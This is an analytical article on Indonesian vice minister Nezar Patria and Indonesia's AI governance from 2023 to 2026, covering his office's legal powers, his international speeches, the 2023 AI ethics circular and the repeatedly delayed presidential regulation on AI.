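# Nezar Patria and Indonesia's public position on AI governance, 2023 to 2026

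## The vice minister's office and its powers over AI policy

Nezar Patria is an Indonesian former newspaper editor who has served since July 2023 as a vice minister in the ministry responsible for telecommunications, the internet and public communication. In that post he has often spoken about the ethics and regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), Indonesia's place in international talks, generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request) and agentic AI (systems that carry out actions, such as transactions, with little human intervention). During the same years the Indonesian government, which had no binding rule written for AI, began drafting a presidential regulation. It is hard to establish that his speeches caused the drafting, because a vice minister has a large public platform but almost no formal power.

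### Career and appointment

Nezar came to government from journalism. The state news agency's report, ANTARA's *Deputy Minister Patria appointed for experience in media* (2023), gives the dates. He worked at DR Magazine from 1999 to 2000, then at the news magazine Tempo until 2008. He was deputy chief editor of the news site CNN Indonesia in 2014 and 2015, then editor-in-chief of The Jakarta Post, an English-language daily. From 2016 to 2019 he also headed the commission for inter-institutional relations at the Press Council, which handles complaints about the press and defends its freedom. He then moved to the state sector, as a director of the postal company Pos Indonesia from September 2020 to April 2022 and as special staff at the ministry for state-owned enterprises from June 2022.

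President Joko Widodo swore in Nezar Patria as deputy communications minister on 17 July 2023, under Presidential Decree 32/M of 2023 (Cabinet Secretariat of Indonesia, *President Jokowi Appoints New Communications Minister, Five Deputy Ministers*, 2023). English-language reports use "deputy minister" and "vice minister" for the same rank. AI was part of the job from the start, as one of several issues. According to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Press Statement of President of the Republic of Indonesia After the Inauguration* (2023), Widodo told reporters that the ministry's first priority was to finish a delayed mobile-phone tower programme caught up in a corruption case. He said he was adding a deputy minister so that the ministry could settle matters of data sovereignty, artificial intelligence, radio frequencies and satellites. Asked why he had picked Nezar, he cited his experience at The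 Jakarta Post, the Press Council and state enterprises, and did not mention any background in technology.

### From Kominfo to Komdigi

Nezar joined the Ministry of Communication and Informatics (Kominfo). Its new minister, Budi Arie Setiadi, took the oath at the same ceremony as Nezar and stayed until Widodo's presidency ended in October 2024. Widodo's successor, Prabowo Subianto, appointed Meutya Hafid, a former television journalist who had chaired the parliamentary commission for defence, foreign affairs and information. The ministry became the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi), and Nezar stayed on under Prabowo.

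According to an organisational document from Komdigi, the formation of Prabowo's cabinet significantly changed the tasks of several ministries, including Komdigi itself, which was previously named Kominfo. Kominfo had four directorates general, the large policy departments of an Indonesian ministry, and two of them dealt with post and telecommunications. Komdigi's founding regulation, the Government of Indonesia's *Peraturan Presiden Republik Indonesia Nomor 174 Tahun 2024* (2024), set up five: digital infrastructure, government technology, the digital ecosystem, supervision of the digital space, and public communication and media. The regulation does not mention AI, but a 2025 ministerial regulation created a directorate for AI and new technologies within the digital ecosystem department.

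Nezar has outlasted one minister and at least one reshuffle. Prabowo changed his cabinet on 1 October 2026, but none of the ten newly sworn-in ministers and vice ministers listed in *Kabinet Prabowo Dirombak, Ini Daftar Menteri dan Wamen Terbaru* (Jumali, 2026) went to Komdigi. On 5 December 2026, the newspaper Jawa Pos still called Nezar vice minister in *Wamenkomdigi Nezar* (Prayoga, 2026), a report on technology and economic productivity.

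### What a vice minister can and cannot do

Indonesian regulations describe a vice minister as the minister's helper. *Peraturan Presiden Republik Indonesia Nomor 22 Tahun 2023* (Government of Indonesia, 2023), which was in force when Nezar arrived, places the vice minister under the minister and answerable to him or her. The vice minister helps to formulate or carry out the ministry's policy and to coordinate strategic policy across its top-level departments. Komdigi's 2024 regulation repeats this almost word for word.

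The 2024 regulation gives the ministry the function of formulating, adopting and implementing policy. The vice minister's job description includes helping with formulation and implementation, but not with adoption, the step at which a proposal becomes the ministry's policy.

The Government of Indonesia's *Peraturan Presiden Republik Indonesia Nomor 60 Tahun 2012 tentang Wakil Menteri* (2012), an older regulation on the rank of vice minister, describes the daily work. A vice minister takes part in the ministry's decision-making, makes recommendations to the minister and monitors the ministry's performance. The minister may also assign a vice minister to stand in at events and chair meetings. The president can assign special tasks, directly or through the minister. A vice minister must follow the minister's policy and instructions and report back to the minister. The regulation does not grant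 vice ministers the power to make rules.

A vice minister depends on the ministry's directorates general for technical support, and under the original text the office may have only a modest administrative unit of its own. So the technical content of a speech on AI may well come from the department that handles AI, whoever delivers it.

In practice this leaves Nezar room to represent Indonesia abroad, lead consultations with companies, universities and civil society, and announce what the ministry intends to do. He represented Indonesia in Seoul in March 2024, when he talked to The Korea Herald about cooperation on AI. In November 2026 he responded for the ministry to the risk of attacks by AI agents in CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026), which reported that Komdigi was preparing rules. He cannot issue a ministerial regulation, which needs the minister's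 signature, or a presidential regulation, which needs the president's.

Both the 2023 and the 2024 regulations call the minister and vice minister a single leadership element of the ministry. Companies therefore have good reason to treat Nezar's statements on planned rules as signals of where the ministry is heading, not just as private opinions. But the same clause, together with his duty of obedience, makes it difficult to separate his views from the ministry's.

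### The ladder of legal instruments

The legal effect of an announcement depends on the document that follows it. Indonesia's Law 12 of 2011 ranks the main types of legislation. The constitution and the decrees of the People's Consultative Assembly rank highest, followed by laws, government regulations, presidential regulations, and the regulations of provinces, regencies and cities. Ministerial regulations are outside this ranking, but the law recognises them separately, and they are binding when a higher rule orders them or when the minister acts within an existing authority. Circulars are guidance and do not count as legislation.

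| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | The minister, or a senior official | No one outside the ministry; it advises the people and firms it addresses | None of its own |
| Ministerial regulation | The minister | People and firms in the ministry's field, within the authority that a higher rule gives | Administrative only, such as blocking a service, where a higher rule allows it |
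| Presidential regulation | The president | Ministries and agencies across government, and others where it implements a higher rule | Administrative only, on the same condition |
| Law | Parliament and the president together | Everyone in its scope | Criminal, civil and administrative |

A regulation can have considerable force even if it ranks low in the legal hierarchy. In 2022 Kominfo used a ministerial regulation, which sat below a government regulation on electronic systems, to require every internet service operating in Indonesia, domestic or foreign, to register with it or face a ban. The New Zealand Embassy in Jakarta's *Indonesia's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that several internet and games companies were briefly banned and then registered. A presidential regulation that only told ministries to write plans would change less, despite its higher rank.

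Indonesia's hierarchy of legal instruments limits what any speech on AI could lead to. The ministry's 2023 ethics circular is at the bottom, and a company that ignores it breaks no rule by doing so. A presidential regulation could oblige every ministry to follow one approach, but it could not create a crime. Criminal penalties aimed at AI developers would need a law, and so would heavy fines unless an existing law already provided for them. A vice minister could not enact such a law, which would have to go through parliament.

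### The starting point in 2023

Indonesia already had an AI policy when Nezar took office. On 10 August 2020 the Agency for the Assessment and Application of Technology, a government research body, launched the National AI Strategy for 2020 to 2045. The New Zealand embassy's summary, written the month Nezar was appointed, describes the strategy as a guideline for the government. The strategy named ethics and policy, infrastructure and data, talent, and industrial research as the areas for government action. Its priority sectors were health, government services, education, food security, and mobility and smart cities.

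The strategy listed the dominance of imported technology among the obstacles to developing AI in Indonesia, years before "AI sovereignty" (a country's ability to run and govern AI with its own data, computing capacity, models and skilled people) became a regular theme of Nezar's. It also noted that Indonesia had no provisions for overseeing AI, and proposed a data ethics board, regulations and national standards. An official who called for AI ethics or for less dependence on foreign systems in 2023 was therefore repeating state policy, at least in outline.

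The plan for a presidential regulation also predates his appointment and came from elsewhere in government. In 2022 the National Research and Innovation Agency (BRIN), which had absorbed the body behind the strategy, set up a research centre for AI and cybersecurity whose tasks included drafting AI rules. KORIKA, an organisation that brings together government, industry, academics and community groups, was on the drafting team. In July 2023, staff at the New Zealand Embassy in Jakarta understood that the rules might become a presidential regulation as early as the end of that year, with implementing rules in effect by the end of 2025. The schedule slipped, and the government was still working on a draft in 2025.

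AI was still subject to existing law, although Indonesia had no rule written for it. The embassy gave the example of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The government had not yet decided whether ChatGPT counted as an "electronic system". If it earned revenue in Indonesia, say from paid subscriptions, OpenAI would have to register it, and the service would then come under Indonesian taxation and content supervision. Existing copyright rules tended to deny protection to chatbot-generated text because no human had created it. Indonesia had no binding duty designed around the risks of AI itself, such as a requirement to test a system before release or to keep a person in charge of its decisions.

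In the Seoul interview in March 2024, eight months into the job, Nezar acknowledged that there was no comprehensive blueprint for regulating AI. The Korea Herald's paraphrase does not make clear whether he meant Indonesia or the world, but neither had one at the time.

### Other voices, and what press reports can prove

Nezar is one of several people who speak on AI for the government, and the most senior of them in the ministry is the minister, Meutya. In June 2026 she recounted her meeting with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and stressed the need for regulation to reduce AI's risks, according to CNN Indonesia's *Menkomdigi Bertemu 'Bapak AI' Dunia, Ini yang Dibahas* (2026). Since Meutya can adopt policy and Nezar cannot, her remarks on regulation are better evidence than his of what the ministry will do.

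Widodo swore in Angga Raka Prabowo as a second vice minister on 19 August 2024, two months before leaving office, as ANTARA's *Menkominfo ungkap alasan penambahan posisi wakil menteri* (2024) reports. According to ANTARA's *Profil Wamenkominfo baru Angga Raka Prabowo*, Angga has been a member of Prabowo Subianto's Gerindra party since 2008, was Prabowo's personal secretary from 2014 to 2017, and ran media for Prabowo's 2024 presidential campaign. Komdigi's founding regulation gives both vice ministers the same general tasks and does not assign AI to either, so Nezar's prominence on the subject must rest on an arrangement inside the ministry, or on habit. If closeness to the president helps to get a presidential regulation signed, Angga would seem better placed than Nezar.

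Two officials below the minister and vice minister are more involved in drafting. Edwin Hidayat Abdullah, the director general for the digital ecosystem, runs the department that formulates and carries out digital ecosystem policy, including AI policy. The secretary general, Ismail, heads the secretariat, whose functions under the Government of Indonesia's 2024 regulation include coordinating and preparing the ministry's legislation. An AI rule from Komdigi would normally pass through both offices before reaching the minister, and much of its wording probably originates there.

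Very little of this work is visible from outside. Most of what the public knows about Nezar's views comes from short news items, many of which restate ministry press releases, and it can be hard to tell whose position they report. *Wamen Nezar*, a Jawa Pos report on AI sovereignty (Prayoga, 2026), is typical. Its headline attributes the message to Nezar, but its one-line summary attributes it to "the government". The file name of the accompanying photograph marks it as the ministry's own material, which weakly suggests that the story came from the ministry but does not prove that the text was a handout. CNN Indonesia's item on AI agents names Komdigi as the source in the headline and the vice minister in the summary.

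Reports like these are good evidence of what Nezar said and when, but not that the ideas were his. Five outlets carrying the same sentence may have copied it from one press release, so the number of articles is a poor measure of his influence. Timing is more useful, particularly where he proposed something specific in public before it appeared in any ministry document, and where it was not already in the 2020 strategy or proposed by a colleague. Even then, the same directorate general could have written both the speech and the policy.

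## 2023 and 2024: voluntary ethics at home, wider participation abroad

In his first eight months in office, Nezar spoke about AI at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and in a newspaper interview in Seoul. He wanted developing countries to have a say in global rules. Kominfo issued its ethics circular between the Bletchley summit and the Seoul interview, and for the time being it relied on companies' voluntary good conduct within Indonesia.

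### Kyoto, October 2023

The forum is a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy. Nezar's panel, on 9 October, discussed the Hiroshima AI process, in which the G7 countries were drafting guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The moderator asked him which risks those developers should tackle first and which technical measures would work best. According to the transcript, the Internet Governance Forum's *High Level Leaders Session on AI* (2023), he named privacy, violations of intellectual property, bias and hallucinations (false output that a system presents as fact). He did not name a technical measure, but other panellists did. Kent Walker of Google described a pixel-level method for identifying AI-made images, and Denise Wong, a Singaporean official, wanted developers to share how they test their models and what kinds of data they train them on.

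Nezar used most of his three minutes to list Indonesian policies: the 2020 national strategy, a business classification for companies that do AI programming, and the personal data law, which he conceded did not specifically address AI. Ethics guidelines were on the way, and he hoped they would combine global principles with "our local wisdom". He then proposed supporting policies on content moderation, on fairness and non-discrimination in the market, and on digital literacy. He did not work these out in detail or explain, for instance, what platforms should have to remove.

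Razak (2023), in *Ministry of Communication and Informatics admits need of more comprehensive regulation*, presented the speech as a call for fuller rules. In the transcript, Nezar said more vaguely that AI governance alone would not be enough and that supportive policies had to accompany it. He was much clearer seven weeks later at a consultation in Jakarta on the draft circular, where he said that Indonesia needed to start thinking about legally binding regulation to protect users and the public, according to *Artificial Intelligence Wujud Baru Teknologi* (2023) in the ministry's magazine, Kominfo Next.

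In Kyoto, the moderator asked which global problems AI developers should help to solve, and Nezar said he was worried about disinformation before Indonesia's 2024 vote. He said the government was working with Google and Meta and was trying to issue regulations on the use of AI to spread information on digital platforms, the only new rules he mentioned there. He also offered Indonesia as a "bridge builder" between countries at different stages of AI development, and made the same offer at Bletchley three weeks later.

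### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government called the summit, held on 1 and 2 November, to discuss frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Nezar mostly talked about more familiar harms. ANTARA (2023) reported that he warned of faulty algorithms and human bias, deepfakes (fabricated but realistic images, video or sound), phishing, copyright and other legal problems, job losses and threats to data privacy.

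He made three points about ethical use. He said everyone who develops or uses AI should take responsibility for its effects over its whole life cycle and plan for the short, medium and long term. He also said governments and others should have a global, inclusive platform for discussing the technology regularly, and that nobody should use AI to cause harm. None of these points was controversial, and only the platform would have required governments to set anything up. On the second day he restated the message as "three Ps": policy, platform and people.

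His recommendations on international cooperation had more content. A second report by ANTARA (2023) gives them as follows:

- Affirmative action for developing countries: global companies should work with local industry, and governments should narrow the digital divide and help AI technology to reach poorer countries.
- Wider participation in the summits, which Nezar thought would draw more countries if they became a global platform like the meetings of the United Nations or the G20.
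- Respect for differences between countries in role, capacity and outlook, so that each could develop and manage AI according to its means.

Nezar also said that summit communiqués should come out of a more open discussion to which all countries were invited. Indonesia itself had been invited and joined the declaration. Bloomberg reported in Fortune (2023) that a British draft had gone to attendees by 19 October. The version Bloomberg saw was dated 16 October, and officials wanted to settle the wording by 25 October, according to The Edge Singapore. Invited governments therefore had at most nine days to comment on that version, and uninvited ones had no formal part in it.

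The draft warned of catastrophic harm from the "most dangerous" capabilities of AI models, but the final version changed "most dangerous" to "most significant". It is not publicly known which government asked for the change.

The result, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists 28 countries and the European Union. It shares much of Nezar's vocabulary. The signatories promised to work "in an inclusive manner", extend their cooperation to more countries and maintain an inclusive global dialogue. They accepted that approaches may differ with national circumstances, which covers most of what Nezar wanted on respect for differences. They also welcomed policies that "could help developing countries strengthen AI capacity building". But the declaration does not commit them to technology transfer or mention partnerships between global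 companies and local firms. The governments chose to hold future talks through existing international bodies and more summits, not the universal platform he preferred.

The inclusive wording should not be credited to his speeches, because he gave them a week after the officials' deadline for the text. Indonesian diplomats may have commented on the draft, but so may diplomats from Brazil, India, Kenya or Nigeria, who had similar reasons to do so.

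The second day supports his complaint better than the declaration does. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a meeting of ten AI companies and eleven governments, counting the European Union, on testing new models for safety. Singapore took part, but Indonesia, China, India, Brazil and all African countries were absent. The leaders' statement from the next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, listed the same eleven (Prime Minister of Canada, 2024). So Indonesia could sign the general principles, but it had no place in the group that dealt directly with the developers. The scientific work was more open, since all participating countries were to have representatives on a panel advising an international report on frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

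At ministerial consultations in Slovenia on the interim report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, Nezar again called for governance that puts the Global South on an equal footing, according to VOI's *The Deputy Minister Of Communication And Information Encourages Equality*. A UN process was closer to what he had wanted at Bletchley. At the 2024 Summit for Democracy, he proposed that Indonesia host a forum of developing countries on AI governance (InfoKomputer's *Kominfo Usulkan Indonesia Jadi Tuan Rumah Tata Kelola AI Global* (2024)).

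### Seoul, March 2024: "Asian values" and autonomous weapons

In the interview with The Korea Herald on 18 March 2024, Nezar gave a cultural explanation for the inequality he had complained about at Bletchley. He argued that the influence of Western values perpetuates an "AI divide" and concentrates the technology's economic and social benefits in the Global North. He said AI systems sometimes carry a Western perspective, so their errors and biases can lead to discrimination and misunderstanding. In his view, developers should adopt an "Asian value as an alternative", which would overcome the bias, and Indonesia and South Korea could lead this effort together.

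He cited a 2023 World Economic Forum report as evidence of the divide. According to the newspaper's summary of it, the gains from AI are concentrated in the North. Nothing in the summary links this to values, and Nezar appears to have made that connection himself.

The argument is weakest here because training a model on different values can reduce cultural bias but does not change who gains economically. If an American company trained a chatbot on a great deal of Indonesian text and paid Indonesian reviewers to grade its answers, the chatbot might handle family, religion and manners much better for Indonesian users, but the subscription income would still go to America. If a company in Jakarta owned a profitable system built on a model trained mostly in English, more of the money would stay in Indonesia, but the bias would remain. Who gains depends on who owns the models, computing capacity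 and data, and who has the skills to use them. Different values also do not prevent hallucination, since a model can invent a court case or a medicine whatever values it was trained on.

The two problems are somewhat connected, because a model that misreads Indonesian customers is less useful to Indonesian businesses. A better cultural fit could therefore raise local earnings a little, but Nezar claimed much more than that.

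Luciano Mazza, a Brazilian diplomat, had discussed the problems separately on the Kyoto panel. He described a market in which a few companies from a few countries build the large models, and recommended supporting local companies that develop applications. He also wanted developers to adjust training to local circumstances. Nezar's own Bletchley list, which included technology transfer and local partnerships, was also a better answer to economic inequality than the one he gave in Seoul.

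People also disagree about whose values count as Asian. Politicians in Singapore and Malaysia made the phrase "Asian values" famous in the 1990s, when they argued that Asian societies rank order and community above individual liberty. The Indian economist Amartya Sen objected in *Human Rights and Asian Values* (1997) that a continent with most of the world's people has no single set of values, and that its traditions include tolerance and freedom as well as discipline. He also pointed out that the people defining Asian values tended to be government spokesmen. Sen's objection has practical consequences for AI because somebody has to decide how a chatbot should answer a question about a strike, a religious minority or a corrupt official, and appealing to "Asian values" does not settle whether that should be a ministry, a company or the users.

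The best reply is to give up the claim about Asia as a whole. The political theorist Daniel A. Bell argued in *East Meets West* (2000) that particular East Asian societies can have good reasons, rooted in their own traditions, for ranking shared values differently from Western liberals. On this view, Nezar needs only to show that models trained mainly on English text serve Indonesians badly and that Indonesians should help correct them, not that all Asians hold a value that no Westerner does. That is a reasonable position, though "Indonesian values" would describe it better, and even Indonesia has hundreds of ethnic groups and several large religions.

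Nezar returned to the idea on 26 June 2025, when he met Sang-Wook Yi on the sidelines of a UNESCO forum on AI ethics in Bangkok. Yi, a philosophy professor, headed the ethics and security division of South Korea's national AI strategy committee. This time Nezar named the values he meant, which ANTARA lists as mutual cooperation, respect for elders and social harmony. He wanted them in AI models so that the models would be culturally rooted and locally relevant. This claim was narrower and easier to defend than his earlier one, because in ANTARA's report he no longer offered the values as a cure for economic inequality. The talks dealt with skills and infrastructure separately.

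Most places value mutual cooperation, but the list does not settle what social harmony would require of a chatbot. It could mean avoiding insults to a religion or avoiding criticism of officials, and Sen's worry was about who gets to choose. Yi's quoted remarks were about spending and education, so they do not show whether he agreed with the list. Both sides also acknowledged a plan by ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, for a regional large language model. This project is more concrete, since people could at least test the model on the region's languages.

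In the Seoul interview, Nezar was asked about AI in war, a subject he had not raised in his reported remarks at Kyoto or Bletchley. He said that governments had to discuss technology that could destroy human beings, and that the world urgently needed rules on autonomous weapons to prevent an AI war. The Jakarta Post, Nezar's old newspaper, published the same remarks in *Indonesia, Korea can bridge global AI divide, says deputy minister* (Kumar, 2024). The military use of AI had been a side issue at Bletchley, and the British chair's summary mentions it only as one further risk.

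Nezar did not say whether he wanted a ban, a requirement that a person approve each attack, or something else, and he did not name a forum for negotiating it. His ministry handles communications, not arms control. The remark is evidence that he thought some AI risks need global rules, but not that Indonesia had proposed any.

### The ethics circular

Budi Arie Setiadi, the minister, signed Circular 9 of 2023 on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 19 December and presented it three days later (VOI's *Kominfo Officially Issues Ministerial Circular On Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2023)). Work on the circular had begun before Nezar's trips. Kominfo announced on 30 August that it was developing an ethical guideline, according to Mondaq's *Draft Circular Letter on Ethical Guidelines for Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a lawyers' note on the draft.

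That draft was for companies in business class 62015, the official category for AI programming. The final circular also covers public and private operators of electronic systems, a far larger group that includes foreign platforms operating in Indonesia (Djawanews' *Resmi Kominfo Terbitkan Surat Edaran Etika Kecerdasan Buatan* (2023)). The ministry also dropped one of the draft's six values, democracy, and added four. The nine in the final text, reproduced in InfoKomputer's *Usai SE Etika AI Terbit Kominfo Siapkan Regulasi Khusus Atur AI*, are inclusivity, humanity, security, accessibility, transparency, credibility and accountability, personal data protection, sustainable development and environment, and intellectual property.

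Most of the definitions are broad. Transparency, for example, concerns the data behind a system, and companies "can" give entitled users access to information about it. The strongest sentence, in the part on responsibilities, is that organisations should ensure that AI does not set policy or take decisions on matters that concern humanity. The law firm AHP, in its client note *The Resurgence of Artificial Intelligence*, softens this to a rule that AI must not be the "sole" determinant, but the Indonesian text has no equivalent of "sole". Read literally, the circular would rule out even an automated decision that a person later checks, although it does not define which matters concern humanity.

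The circular has no penalties. Two weeks before the signing, Nezar said, "So it's just an ethical reference" (Alfarizi and Febriati, 2023, *Indonesia to Issue Circular on AI Code of Ethics This Month*). Budi agreed that it was not legally binding, and said that AI remained subject to existing laws, including those on electronic transactions and personal data. A legislative drafter in the ministry's legal bureau later explained that the ministry chose a circular to fill a legal gap quickly, because binding rules would have taken longer (Nandini, *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial*).

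The circular could have some indirect force in two ways. AHP notes that a 2021 ministerial regulation already required companies in class 62015 to have an internal policy on data and AI ethics, so the circular can guide the content of those policies. A senior official suggested to the firm that the ministry could use Article 40A of the amended electronic transactions law, which lets the government order operators to adjust their systems.

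In January 2024 Nezar said that a company that had followed the circular's ethical values would "blunt the judge's gavel" in a case about AI misuse, while one that had ignored them could expect a harsher sentence (InfoKomputer's *Kominfo Sebut Surat Edaran Tata Kelola AI Jadi Pelengkap UU ITE PDP* (2024)). Judges might well agree, but a circular cannot require them to, and he did not cite a case.

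The text matches some of his themes better than others:

| Theme | Where Nezar raised it | In the circular |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Kyoto, Bletchley, Seoul | Yes, under accessibility, and in a responsibility to prevent racism |
| Privacy | Kyoto, Bletchley | Yes, as a value of its own |
| Copyright | Kyoto, Bletchley | Yes, by reference to existing law |
| Digital literacy | Kyoto | Partly, through education programmes on AI |
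| Deepfakes and disinformation | Kyoto, Bletchley | Not by name; information released to the public must be trustworthy |
| Job losses | Bletchley | No |
| Technology transfer and local partnerships | Bletchley | No |
| Local or Asian values | Kyoto, Seoul | Not as such |
| Autonomous weapons | Seoul | No |

Some of the gaps mean little, because a guideline for companies would not normally cover a weapons treaty and the Seoul interview came three months after the circular. The absence of "local wisdom" is more significant, because Nezar had said in Kyoto that he hoped for it, and the ministry was still drafting the circular then. The nine values would fit almost any country's AI guidelines, and the foreign model he named during the drafting was UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 states had adopted. By contrast, the AI guidelines for financial technology companies that Indonesia's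 Financial Services Authority produced at about the same time start from Pancasila, the Indonesian state philosophy.

The circular omits the copyright questions that generative AI had made urgent. AHP lists them: whether developers may train on other people's works, who counts as the author of the output, and who owns it. The circular comes closest to addressing job losses where it describes AI as a support for human activity and calls for training.

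The ministry's leaders described different next steps after the circular. Budi spoke of a law to be discussed with parliament. Nezar said in January 2024 that Kominfo was preparing a ministerial regulation on AI governance, which would cover more fields and involve wider consultation. According to Nandini, the government later began drafting two presidential regulations, one on a national AI roadmap and one on AI ethics.

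## 2025 and 2026: from a voluntary circular to a draft presidential regulation

In June 2025 Nezar presented Indonesia's AI policy to audiences in London and Bangkok, and in July he said that a binding presidential regulation would follow the 2023 ethics circular. Komdigi then wrote two drafts, one on AI ethics and one on the National AI Roadmap, the government's plan for developing and governing AI. As of 6 December 2026 there was no public record of President Prabowo signing either.

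### London and Bangkok, June 2025

At London Tech Week on 9 June, Nezar said that Indonesia wanted to foster innovation "while safeguarding democratic values", according to Antara News (2025). Most of his remarks were about innovation, including AI in public services, farming, education and finance, and broadband and cloud services for remote islands. The Antara report gives no example of a democratic safeguard, and Kominfo had dropped democracy from the values in its ethics circular eighteen months earlier.

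He went further on 25 June at UNESCO's forum on AI ethics in Bangkok, saying that Indonesia had already built UNESCO's principles of ethics and inclusiveness into "real policies and governance" and that AI regulations would follow soon (VOI's *Komdigi Invites Collaboration Between Countries In Global AI Governance Regulations*). The first claim was somewhat overstated, because the ethics circular was voluntary and the national strategy, which he also counted, dates from 2020, a year before UNESCO adopted its recommendation. He acknowledged that Indonesia still had trouble with regulatory balance, a shortage of skilled people and unequal infrastructure.

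In Bangkok he also told David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, that Indonesia had completed UNESCO's readiness assessment. This is a long questionnaire about a country's laws, society, economy, education and technical infrastructure, which UNESCO uses to identify gaps in the country's preparation for AI. Nezar cited its completion as an achievement, but Antara News' *RI, Alan Turing Institute explore collaboration in AI governance* (2025) reports none of the findings, so it is unclear from his remarks which gaps he expected the new rules to fill. He said he wanted a framework grounded in rights, inclusion and local values as well as risk management. Leslie recommended impact assessments before a system is deployed and audits afterwards, with a mix of binding law and softer professional norms.

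A month later, on 28 July, Nezar and a British embassy official launched a joint report on AI policy. It covered needs, challenges and implications in six areas: digital services, infrastructure, data management, talent, the digital ecosystem, and ethics and inclusivity. It also covered the government's role in bringing companies, academics and communities together. Nezar called the report a foundation for policy recommendations and said it supported the drafting of the roadmap and the regulation, according to Antara News' *Indonesia, UK launch dialogue report guiding AI policy-making* (2025). He also said the first draft of the regulation would be ready by the end of July, three days later. The discussions behind the report may have influenced that draft, but the report itself was published too late to help with much beyond revisions.

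### The white paper and the missed 2025 target

In a ministry statement that July, Nezar announced that a presidential regulation would follow the circular. He said it could apply "in all institutions", and that the Japan International Cooperation Agency and the Boston Consulting Group were helping with the roadmap (VOI's *Komdigi Prepares Presidential Decree For More Binding AI Regulations*). Around the same time, R. Wijaya Kusumawardhana, an expert staff member at the ministry, said the ministry hoped to send a draft for legal review by early August, as a presidential regulation or a higher-ranking legal instrument (Antara News' *Indonesian govt to submit draft AI regulation by August* (2025)). The idea predates Nezar's appointment and did not originate with either man.

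Nezar gave most of the progress reports that summer. On 21 July, when reporters asked about the roadmap's July deadline, he said it was "not delayed", because July was only the deadline for talks with stakeholders (VOI's *Komdigi Calls To Conduct Public Test Roadmap AI In August*). On 7 August he said the drafts were ready for public consultation. He said seven working groups had held about 21 meetings in almost six weeks, some with 300 to 350 people (VOI's *Draft Roadmap And Perpres AI Completed*, 2025). Edwin Hidayat Abdullah, the director general, promised to put the drafts online within days.

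The consultation covered a white paper on the roadmap and a concept for ethics guidelines, according to OECD (2026). The ministry extended the consultation to 29 August. According to Antara News' *Indonesia's AI regulation set for harmonization in late September* (2025), 443 people from government, universities, industry, community groups and the media were involved in drafting the white paper.

OECD's *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026), a policy database entry, gives Indonesia's own description of the white paper, which turns the 2020 strategy into priorities for 2025 to 2029. The white paper lists algorithmic bias, privacy violations, weak data security and misuse as risks, and shortages of computing infrastructure, data, research money and talent as obstacles. According to Juwita (2025), in *AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next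 move*, it also lists eight "quick win" projects, including tools to monitor the free school meals programme, forecast crop yields and track the accounts of village cooperatives. These tools serve President Prabowo's flagship programmes, so the roadmap may be more likely to get his attention than one about ethics alone.

On 29 August Nezar said the regulation would set principles for every sector, including transparency, accountability, safety and respect for copyright, and that companies adopting AI "should not get rid of humans" (VOI's *AI Presidential Decree Is Expected To Strengthen Regulations* (2025)). The 2023 circular contained little about copyright and nothing about job losses, so he was promising to do more than make it binding.

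Nezar's target dates soon changed. In mid-September he told The Jakarta Post that he aimed to "finish the whole legal process by the end of the year" (republished by the Indonesian International Islamic University, UIII, as *AI regulations slated for this year amid talent, investment shortage*, 2025). On 25 September he said that harmonisation, the check for conflicts with other regulations, would begin within days. In October Meutya, the minister, announced that the roadmap regulation would not appear until early 2026. She said the ministry had finished the draft in August and sent it to the State Secretariat, which prepares documents for the president, and that the Law Ministry was reviewing it.

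Nezar could say when Komdigi would finish its own work, but his end-of-year target also depended on the Law Ministry, the State Secretariat and the president, who controlled the later steps.

### Revision in 2026

The new date also passed. On 27 February 2026, *Indonesia's AI regulatory ambitions will face enforcement realities* (Kuniawan, 2026) described the ethics regulation as 90 per cent complete and awaiting the president's signature. But two weeks earlier, the software trade group BSA (2026) had asked for more consultation and objected to the draft's definition of AI, risk categories, monitoring system and incident-reporting rules.

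On 11 June Meutya said that Komdigi had consulted several companies in the United States, adjusted the draft and sent the new version to the State Secretariat, with release planned for 2026 (Antara News, *AI regulation aims to boost productive use of technology*, 2026). The Jakarta Post described American technology companies as putting pressure on the government (Juwita, *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch*, 2026). Neither report identifies a clause that changed because of the companies. The consultation probably explains part of the delay, since the ministry had already sent a draft to the State Secretariat the previous autumn.

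On 27 July the ministry announced that the government had finished drafting the rules on both the roadmap and ethics, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced completion of drafting* (2026). This was at least the third announcement of a finished draft, after Nezar's in August 2025 and Meutya's in June. The rules were still not in force on 30 October, when Nezar again spoke of rules to come, and Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026) reported that the government was still formulating both the roadmap and the ethics guidelines. On 12 November CNN Indonesia described Komdigi as preparing regulation.

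| Date of statement | Speaker | Target | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2025 | Nezar | Public consultation in August, harmonisation by September | VOI |
| 7 August 2025 | Nezar | Roadmap and regulation finished by the end of September | VOI |
| 16 September 2025 | Nezar | Whole legal process finished by the end of 2025 | UIII |
| October 2025 | Meutya | Roadmap regulation issued in early 2026 | Juwita |
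| 11 June 2026 | Meutya | Release during 2026 | Antara News |
| 30 October 2026 | Nezar | No date reported | Antara News |

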